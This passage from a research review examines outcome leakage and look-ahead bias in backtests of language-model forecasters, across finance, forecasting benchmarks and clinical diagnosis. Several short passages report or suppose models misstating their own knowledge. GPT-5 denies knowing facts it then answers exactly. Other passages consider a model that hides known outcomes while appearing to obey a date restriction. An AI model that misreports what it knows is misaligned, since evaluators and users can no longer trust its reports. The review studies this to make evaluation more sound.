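adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + *B*

In the example, the target's adjusted score before the cutoff is 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.17. For a measure where higher is better, such as accuracy, the inflation is subtracted instead. The correction should be reported with a confidence interval and the assumption behind it. A jump at the cutoff is not a suitable correction for the whole backtest, because leakage may be larger or smaller on older questions.

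If neither a known cutoff nor a clean control is available, Zhang and Stadie suggest asking each question in several wordings and comparing the average forecast with its remaining error. Partly leaked information moves forecasts towards the outcomes but not all the way, so higher forecasts tend to go with even higher outcomes. The comparison can reveal leakage but not measure it, and it misses outcomes the model has memorized perfectly, because they leave no error. On real questions, the result depended on how they corrected for the model's overconfidence, so they treat the method as a secondary check.

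### Results on deployed models

Zhang and Stadie tested the jump method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems with known release dates where earlier research had documented contamination. They compared the drop in each target model's solve rate with the drop for control models that had later cutoffs. GPT-4o's solve rate fell 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Both differences were significant, and neither model had a significant jump at the other dates tested. After they adjusted for problem difficulty, GPT-4o's result remained significant but Claude's became borderline.

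The method was less reliable with some newer models. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, because the controls improved more than GPT-5 did on problems released after its cutoff. A significant negative estimate like this is a sign that the controls were a poor match.

For forecasting, they used 1,646 questions that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. In one comparison, they measured how five models' scores changed around July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control. They had chosen GPT-5 before looking at the results because its pattern of scores on later questions was closest to that of their main target, Qwen3.5-35B. In another, they looked for jumps in scores at four models' own training cutoffs, with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls. The table gives each estimate and the smallest effect the test had an 80% chance of detecting. Positive estimates suggest leakage.

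| Comparison | Model | Estimate | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched control, July 2025** | Qwen3.5-35B | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| **Jump at own cutoff** | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
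| | GPT-5.5 | +0.034 | 0.053 |

After the adjustment, no estimate was significantly positive. Before it, all five models had positive gaps in the matched comparison, from +0.006 to +0.060, but only MiniMax-M3's was significant. The estimate for Qwen3.5-35B rose from +0.020 to +0.055 when the researchers used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control instead of GPT-5.

These results don't rule out leakage, because the comparison could easily miss small leaks. The smallest detectable effects range from 0.046 to 0.111. Effects of this size are like moving every forecast from 50% to between 55% and 63% for the correct outcome.

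The matched comparison also divides the questions at July 2025, which isn't the training cutoff of Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.6 or MiniMax-M3. Qwen3.5-35B's developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026, so the model could have learned outcomes from both before and after July 2025. The comparison would not detect leakage that was equally strong in both periods.

Even GPT-5 was a poor match for Qwen3.5-35B. On later questions that were clean for both models, Qwen3.5-35B's advantage over GPT-5 fell by 0.0149 a month. If the same trend had applied throughout the comparison, it would have added about 0.14 to the estimate of +0.020, or seven times its size. Zhang and Stadie use the trend only to judge the direction of the error, which would make leakage look larger than it was. A false alarm is therefore more likely than a missed leak, but the mismatch is too large for the estimate to mean much. For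 DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3, they can't rule out a mismatch that would hide leakage.

### The jump in GPT-5.5's scores

The researchers found stronger evidence of leakage when they compared GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts from two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. ForecastBench had collected those forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so they couldn't contain leaked outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* documentation lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 December 2025. GPT-5.5's advantage over the archived forecasts was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before that date than in the 90 days after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

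The jump was also significant with windows of 60 days (+0.087) and 120 days (+0.061). GPT-5.5's advantage changed little over the months after the cutoff, and correcting for the slight trend reduced the main estimate only to +0.074. Moving the assumed cutoff 30 or 60 days later shrank the jump by about as much as expected if the real change happened on 1 December.

One weakness is that only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff. Another is that the method found a significant jump of +0.030 on 1 April 2026, when there should have been none. Jumps at other dates without a cutoff reached 0.048 in size. Even the lower end of the main estimate's interval is larger than any of these false jumps. Moving the assumed cutoff 60 days earlier gave a result that was inconsistent with just one change, on 1 December, but only 18 questions resolved before that earlier date.

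The archived forecasts were also imbalanced in how long before resolution they were made. When the researchers kept only those made 10–75 days before resolution, the jump rose to +0.108. They chose this range after noticing the imbalance, and it left only 31 questions before the cutoff.

For the same model and date, the comparison with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave only +0.034, which was not significant. Zhang and Stadie note that both controls have January 2026 cutoffs, so they could have learned many of the same outcomes. Subtracting their scores would then remove part of GPT-5.5's leakage. The archived forecasts are clearly a better reference, and GPT-5.5 probably did benefit from leakage near its cutoff. The size of that benefit is less certain because the sample is small and there were false jumps elsewhere.

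### From an average to a single forecast

Even a perfect estimate of average inflation can't identify which forecasts leaked. Suppose a model without leaked information would give a 60% chance to what actually happens on each of 100 questions, and the average inflation is about 0.016. The model may have remembered ten outcomes perfectly and forecast the other 90 without leaked information, or leaked information may have raised all 100 forecasts slightly, from 60% to 62%. The adjusted score is right on average in both cases, but in the first case only the ten remembered forecasts need correction.

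The estimates also measure the net effect of leaked information. A misleading report can make one forecast worse while a helpful one improves another. If the two effects cancel out, the average inflation is zero, even though leaked information affected both forecasts.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a single answer from a model trained on the outcome also can't show what the model would have forecast without that training. This is true even of a wrong answer, which could be an honest mistake or could come from a model that knows the outcome and imitates what people believed at the time.

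The forecasting results don't show whether a rationale would have revealed the leak, because the prompt asked for only a probability and the researchers turned reasoning off where they could.

Researchers could test this by collecting rationales from before and after the cutoff, auditing their claims, and measuring the jump again using only forecasts whose rationales passed. A remaining jump would suggest that some of these forecasts contained hidden leaks, but it would not show which ones. The audit would probably reject more forecasts from before the cutoff than after it, so the researchers would also have to check that the remaining questions were still comparable.

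## Experiments that add or remove the leaked information

In an experiment, researchers can add or remove a leak and keep everything else the same, whereas in comparisons around a training cutoff they have to infer a leak from a change in scores. If a model forecasts the bridge's reopening once with the June report in its prompt and once without it, the difference between the two forecasts is the effect of the report.

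### Leaked pages in the search results

El Lahib and colleagues first measured how often search engines' date filters fail. For each of about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus, they collected roughly 100 pages through Google's date filter and nearly as many through DuckDuckGo's. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. Two people also rated 134 of the pages. They agreed with the model 76% of the time, and most disagreements were by one point.

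Besides later edits, boxes of related stories and revealing omissions, the researchers found pages with wrong dates. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so a tester who checked the marked date would still have accepted the page. Leaks were more common in the results for older questions, probably because older pages have had longer to be edited. About 46% of the Google results for questions opened in 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions opened in 2025.

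For the experiment itself, they took 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's training cutoff, so the model couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. For every one of these questions, the search had returned a page rated 4. The model then made forecasts from different sets of pages:

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
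|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| **No relevant later information (0)** | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| **Weak hints up to the answer (2–4)** | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| **Strong hints or the answer (3–4)** | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| **The answer only (4)** | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Clean pages hardly changed the mean score, while the leakiest set more than halved it. This clearly shows that leaked pages can inflate a backtest, but the difference of 0.134 is probably larger than the inflation in an ordinary backtest. The researchers chose questions whose answers the search had revealed, and they gave the model only the leaky pages, which a normal search would mix with dozens of harmless ones. The same model also picked out the leaky pages, so it may have selected the ones it would find most convincing.

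Even with the answer in its prompt, the model sometimes made large errors. The median of 0.014 means that at least half the forecasts were within about 12 percentage points of the outcome, so a minority of bad forecasts must account for most of the mean of 0.129. Some pages rated 4 may not have contained the answer. The prompt may also have contributed to the errors, because it stated that the conditions for a yes had not yet been met and warned that search snippets could have ambiguous dates. A model that followed the prompt closely had some reason to distrust a report that the event had happened.

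### Outcomes planted in the weights

Removing an outcome from a model's weights is much harder than removing a page from its prompt, so Zhang and Stadie added outcomes instead. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the same 95 million tokens of text, mostly from Wikipedia. Into this text they mixed short news reports, encyclopaedia entries and analysts' notes that another model had written about 988 forecasting questions. The documents for one copy stated the real outcomes, and those for the other were the same except that they left the outcomes out. A checking model had to be able to answer each question from the first version but not from the second.

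Both twins therefore gained the same background, but only the informed twin could have learned the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each question a dose of 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies, and measured inflation as the uninformed twin's Brier score minus the informed twin's. Inflation was indistinguishable from zero with no copies (−0.003), and rose to about 0.01 with 1 copy, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. At 64 copies, the informed twin's forecasts had moved an average of 14 percentage points towards the outcome.

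The uninformed twin also improved. On the questions that the documents covered, its Brier score was 0.036 better than the original model's, a larger difference than the average inflation of 0.024 from the planted outcomes. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training in general, but later background can evidently matter as much as the outcome itself.

The informed twin also learned a general tendency to favor no, which no document stated. The answer was no for 83% of the planted outcomes, and this twin's probability of yes fell by 9–10 percentage points relative to the other twin's, even on questions for which it had seen no documents. A rationale wouldn't cite such a tendency as a fact, so an audit that checks the date of each claim can't detect it. On questions that resolved after the planted period, where yes was more common, the tendency made the twin's Brier score 0.028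 worse.

These doses don't translate directly to ordinary training, because 95 million tokens is a tiny amount of text and the documents were all alike. Zhang and Stadie therefore also re-analysed results from the Hubble models, which other researchers had trained from scratch with test questions and answers copied into the training text a known number of times. Even for a model trained on 500 billion tokens, one copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. These tests measured general question answering, not forecasting.

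### The partial-recall formula and its misses

The twins also allow a test of Zhang and Stadie's formula for how much a partial leak improves a score. The formula assumes that leaked information moves the honest forecast *h* a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome *y*, so the leaked forecast is

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

Subtracting *y* from both sides gives the remaining error:

*p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*)

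If *b*₀ = (*h* − *y*)² is the honest Brier score, the leaked score is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The inflation is the difference between the two:

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*)

If the honest forecast is 0.4, the event happens and *w* is 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.7. The Brier score then falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is again three quarters of the full gain.

To test the formula, the researchers estimated a single *w* for each dose from how far the informed twin's probabilities moved. It was 0.24 with one copy and 0.42 with 64. They then sorted the questions into five groups by the uninformed twin's error, which stands in for *b*₀, and predicted the inflation in each. The prediction fell within the 95% confidence interval for four groups at 16 copies and for three at 64 copies. Observed inflation at 64 copies rose from 0.010 in the easiest group to 0.128 in the hardest, which matches the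 broad pattern the formula predicted.

The formula missed by the most on the hardest questions, where its prediction was too high. Sorting questions by the twin's error could distort the result, because that error depends on the outcome and is also used to calculate inflation. The researchers therefore repeated the test with questions sorted by how uncertain the human forecasters had been beforehand. The table shows both versions for 64 copies, with the questions split into thirds.

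| | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorted by twin's error: predicted** | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.185 |
| **Sorted by twin's error: observed** | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.112 |
| **Sorted by crowd's uncertainty: predicted** | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.127 |
| **Sorted by crowd's uncertainty: observed** | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.053 |

The formula fits the second version less well. Inflation didn't rise with the crowd's uncertainty, and with 16 copies it was −0.001 in the most uncertain third of questions, where the formula predicted 0.125. The value of *w* seems to fall as questions get harder. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the formula gives an upper limit on inflation for the hardest questions. An auditor also can't find the most inflated forecasts just by looking for the questions on which people were least sure.

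The experiment with leaked pages also suggests uneven effects, with the pages probably settling many questions almost completely and having little effect on others. The mean Brier score fell from 0.242 to 0.108, which is consistent with a single *w* of about 0.33. But a single *w* would shrink every question's score by the same proportion, so the median would have fallen from 0.102 to about 0.046, rather than to the observed 0.014.

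### Hindsight in the wording of a prompt

A prompt can contain hindsight without stating an outcome. The most relevant experiments come from medicine. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) study how access to a patient's future data changes models' clinical judgement. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) examines how researchers write the cases used to test models. Tests of diagnostic ability often use summaries of hospital notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis.

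They gave four models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked for the most likely of 50 groups of diagnoses. Accuracy was 25.4% with a description based on what the hospital recorded on arrival, 39.7% with a summary like those in existing tests, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge notes. The gaps were similar on a second set of patients. Rewriting the arrival record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so style explains little of the difference.

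When Zhu and colleagues deleted the names of diagnoses from every version, accuracy fell by 3–5 points but the gaps stayed the same. Other words still pointed to the diagnosis, such as "melena", a term for black stools that suggests bleeding in the gut. A doctor might have written that word when the patient arrived, or chosen it later because it fitted the diagnosis. The arrival records also lacked a doctor's account of the patient's current symptoms, so the researchers treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

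They also gave the case descriptions to six AI agents that could order examinations. All six scored higher with the later text, but their ranking barely changed. So a leaky test may still be useful for comparing models if the leak helps them all about equally. That is less likely in a backtest, where models have different training cutoffs and so know different outcomes.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) isolates the effect of which facts a model sees. GPT-5.5 tried to diagnose patients by requesting facts without knowing what each request would return. After three requests, its accuracy was 33.1%. The model then saw the complete case, except for the official diagnosis, and chose the most useful facts. A fresh run that received only the top three reached 73.5%.

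Many requests had returned nothing new, so three requests produced only about two facts on average. The fresh run still reached 63.0% when Ling gave it the same number of facts. The gap also remained when the model chose from a fixed menu instead of writing its own requests. The study included only cases that models could diagnose from the full record, which probably makes the advantage look larger than it would be in general.

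This result comes from diagnosis, not forecasting, but it is relevant to the problem of a model that lists only the early facts that fit a known outcome. Every fact Ling's model chose was a real finding about the patient, yet the selection alone made a difference of about 30 percentage points. Checking the facts one at a time would not reveal this effect.

### What happens to the rationale as the dose rises

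None of these experiments measured how rationales changed as the researchers added leaked information. El Lahib and colleagues asked the model for a rationale that described what would happen if nothing changed and sketched a path to each answer, but they report only Brier scores. Zhang and Stadie calculated each probability from the scores the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, so their twins wrote no explanations. The clinical studies scored diagnoses.

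This leaves unclear whether rationales reveal more of the leak as exposure increases. With one planted document, a model might lean towards the outcome without mentioning it, and with 64 it might state the outcome openly. Or heavier exposure might make its forecasts more confident without making its rationales more revealing. Researchers could settle this by having both twins write a rationale at every dose, then auditing the claims without knowing which twin wrote which. This would also provide a count of missed leaks, which audits of ordinary models lack.

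### Hiding names and dates

Other researchers try to remove the leaked information. An early approach was to hide any details that would let the model recognise the event. In the bridge example, a tester would delete the names of the town and the builder, and all the dates. In 2023, Glasserman and Lin used such anonymisation to study look-ahead bias, the financial term for leakage, in stock forecasts that GPT models made from news sentiment.

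Anonymisation can fail because the remaining details identify the event, as they often did for gpt-6-luna with undated economic data and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with unnamed cancer trials. It can also add a new clue. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the names of diagnoses with a placeholder, the accuracy of a simple text classifier rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, because the placeholder showed where a diagnosis had been. Deleting the names outright avoided this.

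Names also carry legitimate information. Without the town's name, a model can't use the council's public record of late repairs, which any forecaster could have looked up in March. A name can also mislead a model. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) cites Glasserman and Lin's finding that a model's long-standing impression of a company affects its expectations even when the text suggests the company's fortunes are about to reverse. Hiding the name removes that distortion too, so anonymised forecasts could be more accurate than the originals even if there was a leak.

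A change in score after anonymisation therefore doesn't measure leakage by itself. Testers could also anonymise questions from after the training cutoff, whose outcomes the model can't have learned in training. Any change in score on those questions must come from removing background knowledge or distortion. A larger drop on the older questions would suggest leakage, provided that names are equally useful in both periods.

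### Training only on earlier text

Models trained on date-limited text include *DatedGPT*'s annual models and Talkie, a "vintage" model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in 2026. The method depends on correct dates for the training text, and web pages edited after their listed dates could leak later information, as they can in a date-limited search.

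The main drawback of training a model with an early cutoff is lower capability. Merchant and Levy point out that training a leading model just to run backtests would be extremely expensive, and that money alone wouldn't solve the problem. Today's models learn from trillions of tokens, many of which developers collected recently, so there may not be enough older text to train an equally good model.

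A date-limited model also can't show how well an existing model forecasts, because it is a different model. When it is used as a stand-in, its background knowledge is out of date by the time of the last questions, as with any clean control. Date-limited models are better suited to historical research, where a forecast made without leaked knowledge is useful even if the model is weaker.

### Correcting the output as the model writes

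Merchant and Levy propose a cheaper method that leaves the large model's weights alone. A language model gives every possible next word a score before it chooses one. Their method, divergence decoding, adjusts those scores with two much smaller models. One has trained on the material to forget, such as text from after the as-of date, and the other on material to keep. If *P* is the large model's probability for a word, *f* is the forget model's and *k* is the keep model's, the corrected probability is proportional to

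*P* × (*k* / *f*)^*α*

The number *α* sets the strength of the correction. Words that the forget model favours become less likely, and words on which the small models agree stay as they were.

Suppose the large model is completing a sentence about the bridge and assigns 80% to "reopened" and 20% to "closed". The forget model assigns the same probabilities, while the keep model assigns 50% to each. With *α* = 1, "reopened" gets 0.8 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.5 and "closed" gets 0.2 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.5, so the large model's preference disappears. With *α* = 0.5, "reopened" still gets 67%. A second version of the method bans the words on which the small models differ most.

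In one test, the researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to suggest takeover targets for companies whose real takeovers it had memorised. The correction made it name the real targets significantly less often and barely lowered its score on a general knowledge test. But the researchers already knew which deals they wanted the model to forget. A backtest would require training the small model on everything that might reveal any of the outcomes.

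Their other financial test weakened old impressions rather than knowledge of the future, because the forget model learned about two airlines from 2014–2016 reports and the keep model from 2022–2024 reports. The correction changed which shares the model picked, but the test didn't measure whether it made forecasts rely less on later knowledge. The method is also sensitive to format. If the large model starts a list with a company's name and the small models would start it with a ticker symbol, the difference between the small models' scores is mostly noise.

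The correction acts on the large model's wording but leaves its knowledge in place. It might stop the model from writing "the bridge reopened on 12 June" without changing its 95% forecast, since the number 95 isn't specific to the later text. Someone reading the rationale would then no longer see the leak, even though it still affected the forecast. Merchant and Levy didn't test this, but it would be easy to check by comparing forecasts as well as wording before and after the correction.

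### Frozen archives

The most direct remedy for leaks through search is to replace the live web with an archive that nobody can edit. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, built one in 2025 from pages it had saved before its questions resolved. But it ranked those pages using live Google results, so the ranking could still reflect some hindsight.

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replace live search with an archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Their software checks each item's exact time before showing it to a model. They took 216 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and set each question's as-of date to the day before the market closed, or to the end of the archive if that came first. Nine openly available models then forecast the outcomes with and without access to the archive.

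Access improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, with its score falling by 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. This is more encouraging than El Lahib and colleagues' result, in which clean pages made almost no difference. But Ye and colleagues chose their questions using a model that knew the outcomes. The model searched the archive for evidence supporting the actual outcome, and they kept only questions with strong evidence. That probably favoured questions on which the posts supported the correct answer, so the gain from search is likely to be smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

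The archive may also still contain some hindsight. It excludes posts with low vote scores and submissions with fewer than three comments. If votes and comments arrived after the as-of date, posts that turned out to be right could have been more likely to stay in.

The archive doesn't remove anything from a model's weights, so a newer model might know the outcomes. All nine models in the experiment were older than the questions. Ye and colleagues plan to keep adding newly resolved markets. They would need to extend the archive too, since it already ended a median of 23 days before the markets closed.

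A frozen archive also leaves out most of the evidence a good forecaster would use. This one covers 20 Reddit communities and doesn't systematically collect news or official data. Search helped most on sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in detail beforehand. It hurt most on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and models without search usually answered no. With search, they found enthusiastic posts from fans and too often switched to yes.

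## Testing what a model recalls, separately from its forecast

A tester can check which outcomes a model learned in training by using a recall query, which asks for a past outcome without providing the evidence used in the forecast. In the bridge example, the query would name the bridge, ask whether it had reopened by 1 July 2025, and allow "unknown" as an answer. A model that answers yes with near certainty has probably learned the outcome, but it is harder to tell whether it used that knowledge in its forecast.

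### What GPT-4o could recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for economic figures and gave it only the name of each figure and the date. The model's cutoff was October 2023, and its average errors were much larger after that date:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Unemployment rate** | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| **GDP growth** | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| **S&P 500 share index, daily close** | 0.6% | 16.9% |
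| **Share prices, largest companies** | 11.3% | 27.3% |
| **Share prices, smallest companies** | 24.7% | 97.8% |

The model remembered widely reported figures best, and recent ones better than old ones.

A small error on a recall query is evidence of memory only if the prompt leaves out context that would help the model estimate the answer. When the researchers added the index's two previous closing levels to the prompt, the error was 0.5% before the cutoff and 0.6% after it, because the index rarely moves far in a day. The only sign of memory was how often the model got the direction of the change right, which was on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after.

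The researchers also told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked it for quarterly GDP growth. When only the system message (the developer's standing instructions) contained the instruction, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of later ones. When the user's message repeated the instruction, the model gave no answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the other 13 right.

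A model that knew the figures and withheld them would also produce the second result, which looks like obedience. For the same reason, Lopez-Lira and colleagues' proof that known outcomes can't reveal forecasting ability also applies to models trained to forget, unless someone can check what the training removed from the weights. A correct answer to a recall query shows that the model knows the outcome, but a failed query doesn't rule out that knowledge, because another prompt might elicit it.

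### The Kodak query

The proof does not rule out tests that add an assumption. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, assume that without leakage, a model's forecasts would be no more accurate where its recall is stronger. They can then look for memory by checking whether accuracy rises with recall over thousands of forecasts.

Their recall query gives Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. It asks whether the closing share price went up or down from the previous trading day, and allows one word: up, down or unknown. The researchers don't rely on the word alone. They read the probability that the model assigns to each of the three answers before it picks one, and define Lookahead Propensity, or LAP, as

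LAP = *P*(up) + *P*(down)

A value near 1 means that the model commits to a direction, and a value near 0 means that it answers "unknown".

On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day, its shares traded up about 318%. When asked about that day with no news in the prompt, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" and less than 0.00001 to each of the other two answers.

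In a separate prompt, the model had to classify the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients" as good, bad or neutral for the share price. It answered "good" with full confidence because the loan "boosts prospects". An audit of the claims in this rationale would find nothing wrong. The recall query shows that the model had memorized what happened next, so the forecast could rely on leaked knowledge that the rationale doesn't mention. But almost anyone would call such a loan good news, so the model might have given the same answer without that memory.

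LAP also measures only how confidently a model recalls a direction, so a model that confidently recalls a rise when the shares fell gets the same LAP as one that is right. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether the recalled direction, *P*(up) − *P*(down), predicted the actual return. It did only in the half of cases with higher LAP, where a certain "up" went with a return about 0.6 percentage points higher than a certain "down". This is evidence of memory, but the memory was poor. Half of the returns in the sample were rises or falls of more than about 1%. By a rough calculation, answers that were always right would have produced a gap of at least 1.7 points, so many of the confident answers must have been wrong.

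### From recall to forecast

To test whether memory fed the forecasts, Gao and colleagues used 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023. The model rated each one as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's shares. They then fitted this equation, with adjustments for the company and the date:

next-day return = *a* × forecast + *b* × LAP + *c* × forecast × LAP

The number *a* is how much the return rises with each step up in the forecast when the model recalls nothing, and *c* is how much more it rises when LAP is 1. If *c* is positive, the forecasts predict returns better where recall is stronger, as leakage would produce.

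The estimates were 0.141 for *a* and 0.162 for *c*. One step in the forecast was associated with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when LAP was 0, and 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1. When LAP was ignored, the figure was 0.209 points. The standard deviation of LAP was 0.415, so a rise of one standard deviation added 0.415 × 0.162 = 0.067 points, or 32% of 0.209. Average LAP was almost the same, at 0.414, so if all of *c* is due to memory, about a third of the forecasts' apparent power came from memory.

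In a second test, the model read the openings of 106,994 earnings-call transcripts and forecast each company's capital spending two quarters ahead. A rise of one standard deviation in LAP added 12% to the forecast's effect. LAP was above 0.5 for only 2.1% of the transcripts, so this result rests on few cases.

In one of those cases, the model was asked about Amazon's third quarter of 2020 without a transcript, and it gave a probability of about 0.97 that capital spending had gone up. Spending had jumped from 5.5% of assets to 9.0%. But when the model read the April 2020 transcript, it forecast only a slight increase over the next year, citing COVID-19 investments in safety and operations. If the model's memory affected this forecast at all, the effect wasn't strong enough to make it predict a large increase.

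### What changed after the cutoff

Llama-3.3-70B's cutoff is December 2023. LAP stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 share-price queries about 2024, and *c* was no longer statistically significant in either test. Gao and colleagues take this to confirm that memory had caused the earlier pattern. The table compares the two periods. The *t*-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.

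| | Share returns | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| **Before: effect of one step in the forecast** | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| **Before: added by one standard deviation of LAP** | 0.067 (*t* = 3.64) | 0.065 (*t* = 2.01) |
| **After: effect of one step in the forecast** | 0.436 | 0.230 |
| **After: added by one standard deviation of LAP** | 0.058 (*t* = 1.06) | 0.091 (*t* = 1.35) |

The bottom row, calculated from the published coefficients, shows that the added effects were about as large as before but less precisely estimated, so their lack of significance is less reassuring than it seems. They could be due to chance. If they are real, something else that varies with LAP must be responsible, because memory can't explain them when LAP is practically zero everywhere.

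The capital spending data contain a further sign of this. After the cutoff, the recalled direction still predicted spending significantly (*t* = 2.98), although the model can't have learned those outcomes. For this period, the researchers compared different companies in the same industry, not each company with its own past, so the answers may simply have reflected which companies were known for investing heavily.

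LAP may also have collapsed after the cutoff because the model learned to answer "unknown" to questions about any later date, whatever it could recall. In the share-price test, about 90% of LAP values before the cutoff were 0.001 or more, even though the model often answered "unknown". After the cutoff, every value was 0.0001 or less.

The return forecasts had about twice as much effect in 2024 as in the years before the model's training cutoff, so simply comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff would have shown no sign of leakage. Unusual market conditions in 2024 could explain the difference, whereas the recall test compares forecasts within the same period.

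### Recall under one prompt, memory under another

At a finance conference in May 2026, Jingyu He's *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) raised a more basic objection to an earlier version of the work. The recall query and the forecasting request are different prompts, so what a model recalls in response to the first is only a proxy for the memory it uses in the second. The recall query can detect memory that the model doesn't use in its forecast, and it can miss memory that the model does use.

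A recall test can overstate the effect of leaked knowledge, because a model may recall an outcome when asked and still not use it in a forecast, as seems to have happened with Fezzi's cancer trials. It can also understate the effect, because a headline could quite plausibly bring back a memory that the date alone doesn't. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed GPT-4o a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the exact day 47% of the time for dates before its cutoff and 8% of the time for later dates.

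Jingyu He also pointed out that recall may be strongest for large companies and dramatic events. If headlines about them are easier to interpret, forecasts will be more accurate where LAP is high even if the model never uses its memory. One proposed check would repeat the test with recall queries about the wrong company or the wrong date. If those queries predict accuracy just as well, the pattern reflects fame rather than memory of the outcome.

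A more direct check is to hide the company's name and the date, ask for the forecast again, and see whether the original forecast was closer than the new one to the direction the model recalls. This seems the better test because it tests whether memory affected the forecast itself. Hiding names also removes background knowledge the model could fairly use, but that loss shouldn't consistently push forecasts away from what the model recalls.

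The discussion also includes a case where the test fails completely. Suppose a model forecasts returns as numbers, making genuine forecasts for half the companies and copying the outcome exactly for the other half. In both halves, a forecast one point higher goes with a return one point higher on average. The slope is the same, so *c* is zero, even though half of the forecasts are leaked. The June 2026 revision of Gao and colleagues' work excludes this case by assumption. The case matters less for their main test, where the forecast can only be −1, 0 or +1, because getting more directions right makes the slope steeper there.

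### When "unknown" doesn't mean unknown

LAP also depends on a model reporting what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with what models actually knew, using 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, economic figures and interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model had to choose the right value from a short list. In another, it also had to state whether it knew the value or was guessing. The researchers measured knowledge only on figures that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would have scored about 27% on these.

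GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it was right about 75% of those from the period its knowledge covered and 33% of later ones. In one case, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "guessed" $55.51, which was exactly right.

When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each event, the share of answers in which it claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. A backtest limited to the questions that GPT-5 said it couldn't answer would still contain many remembered outcomes.

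Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the Kodak test, was no more accurate than chance for dates after mid-2021, but its answers still indicated that it had knowledge of dates up to early 2023. For the last years before its cutoff, LAP may therefore measure the model's confidence in its knowledge more than its actual memory. The evidence is mixed, though, because on share prices Llama was right more often than its answers indicated. Picking a value from a list is also easier than recalling a direction with no options to compare, so the two tests may detect memories of different strength.

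### A portfolio built from memory

Recalled outcomes can also serve as a benchmark for a whole set of forecasts. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, gave GPT-4o about 175,000 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024, without their dates, and asked whether each one would strengthen or weaken the currency concerned. A trading strategy bought the two currencies with the best balance of news and sold the two with the worst. It had a Sharpe ratio above 0.7. (This ratio divides the average return, above that of a safe investment, by how much the return varies.)

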